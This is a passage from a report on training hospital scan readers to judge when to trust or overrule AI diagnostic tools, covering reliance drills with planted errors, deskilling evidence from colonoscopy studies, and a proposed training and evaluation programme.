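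*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on AI in cancer diagnosis, gives a reason to expect practice with AI to help. A learner who starts work with a more accurate understanding of the task should be better able to judge each prediction. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here trained professionals on cases where the AI did better than they did and then measured how often they rejected good advice.

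### Planting errors in daily work

A hospital could also plant errors in the scan tool's output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call such a test a reliance drill. The employer secretly makes the AI's output worse during ordinary work and checks whether the user notices. The drill resembles the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

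Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. An error planted to test for over-reliance must therefore be one that the person could have caught. A bleed too faint for most radiologists to notice would test their eyesight more than their reliance on the tool.

Their main example is a doctor who uses a language model to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one draft in a thousand, the software would insert a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send the email, the software would block it and point out the error. Doctors who repeatedly missed these errors might take a course on staying vigilant, while misses across a department would suggest that the employer should change the procedure or withdraw the AI.

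Drills have ethical costs even if they work:

- A planted error could harm a patient if the safeguard failed or an emergency arrived during the drill. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills, and would keep them out of live work altogether where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons.
- Staff may become anxious if they know that their employer could be tricking them at any moment.
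- People may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice.
- Some may switch to AI tools that the employer does not monitor.

Hunter and colleagues recommend a discussion after each drill to explain its purpose and repeat that the AI is often right. Telling staff in advance that drills will happen, though not when, would also make the deception easier to justify.

A hospital could avoid altering the output for a current patient by adding old scans, with errors planted in the AI output, to the worklist and removing them before anyone acts on the report. This could still delay care, because a patient with a bleed might wait while the reader examines an old scan.

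Drills would also provide little information about any one reader. If one scan in a thousand contained a planted error, someone who reads 30 scans a night would encounter one about every 33 nights. Ten drills would take nearly a year of nightly work, and a reader who caught eight of the errors could still have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The results would be more useful for judging the department as a whole, and using them to punish individuals would be unreliable and unfair. The hospital should also count how often readers reject correct outputs.

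Drills may not reduce over-reliance on AI tools. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students that could test this, but they leave it to future work.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Knowing when a tool fails helps only operators who can do better without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that doctors may lose this ability. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 highly experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4%.

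The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could explain some or all of the decline. It also covered only a few months. But the decline is large enough for a hospital to take seriously.

Such a loss would gradually make the scan readers' training useless. If their own accuracy on portable scans fell from 80% to the tool's 60%, they would gain nothing by overruling the tool on those scans. If it fell further, they would do better to follow the tool, even though they know it is unreliable.

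How much skill operators lose may depend on how much the tool does. When Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of the life-support aid, students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated version, which carried out the repairs itself. A tool that points to a suspected bleed leaves the reader more to do than one that writes the report.

Trainees face a different danger, which Ong and colleagues call "never skilling". They may never acquire the skill. Ong and colleagues note that people once feared calculators would ruin students' mathematics, and that schools adapted. They doubt the comparison is fully reassuring, because AI takes over judgement and interpretation, which are central to a doctor's expertise.

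Supervision may help operators learn how far to trust AI tools. Ong and colleagues describe a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students for a year while they used AI under experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with it later reported greater AI literacy, and those with greater literacy reported more critical thinking. However, the students rated themselves, and some may have overestimated their abilities.

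Regular practice without the tool is a sensible safeguard, but researchers have not yet established how much is enough, or whether it would have prevented the decline in the Polish centres.

### A programme for the scan readers

A hospital could combine these methods as follows. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the method in an experiment, though not necessarily with people who read head scans.

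| Part | What readers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Read 200 old scans without the tool, to show where each reader is weak | Only plausible |
| Briefing | Learn the tool's operating limits and error rates | Tested as a general warning, which did little by itself; more specific figures are only plausible |
| Practice with failures | Work through both missed bleeds and false flags, and learn the diagnosis after each | Tested on students in a simulator, one type of failure at a time |
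| Practice in accepting advice | Work through bleeds that the tool catches and they tend to miss | Only plausible, although feedback helped students judge a chatbot |
| Written rules | Write down when to overrule the tool, then correct the rules against the hospital's figures | Writing rules tested on lay people, about half of whom got them right; correcting them is only plausible |
| Feedback at work | Receive the confirmed diagnosis for scans they have read | Tested on students; only plausible for readers |
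| Planted errors | Meet occasional old scans with wrong outputs | Only plausible |
| Work without the tool | Read some scans unaided every month | Only plausible |
| Retraining | Repeat the relevant practice when the supplier changes the tool | Only plausible |

At two minutes a scan, the baseline would take each reader nearly seven hours, so a small hospital might start with 50 scans and accept less precise results.

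People who work in the field support several of these parts, though their support doesn't show that the parts work. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess a patient before they see the AI's advice, practise in simulations with deliberately wrong advice, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want the armed forces to introduce AI gradually and to keep training and evaluating its operators, as the forces do with aircrew. They also expect that people who learn that safer technology tempts them to take risks will correct themselves. The results for the Berlin students who had only heard a warning give reason to doubt that such knowledge is enough.

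The hospital could test the programme while introducing it by choosing at random which readers train first, then giving everyone the same set of scans before the rest begin. Suppose that when readers are right and the tool is wrong, they keep their judgement in 40% of cases without training and 60% with it. The hospital would need about 100 such cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if only a few readers supplied them. These cases arise on only about ten scans in 200, so the test set would need many more wrong outputs than ordinary work contains. It should also include plenty of bleeds that the tool catches and readers often miss. Otherwise, the programme could appear to succeed by teaching readers to distrust all the tool's outputs.
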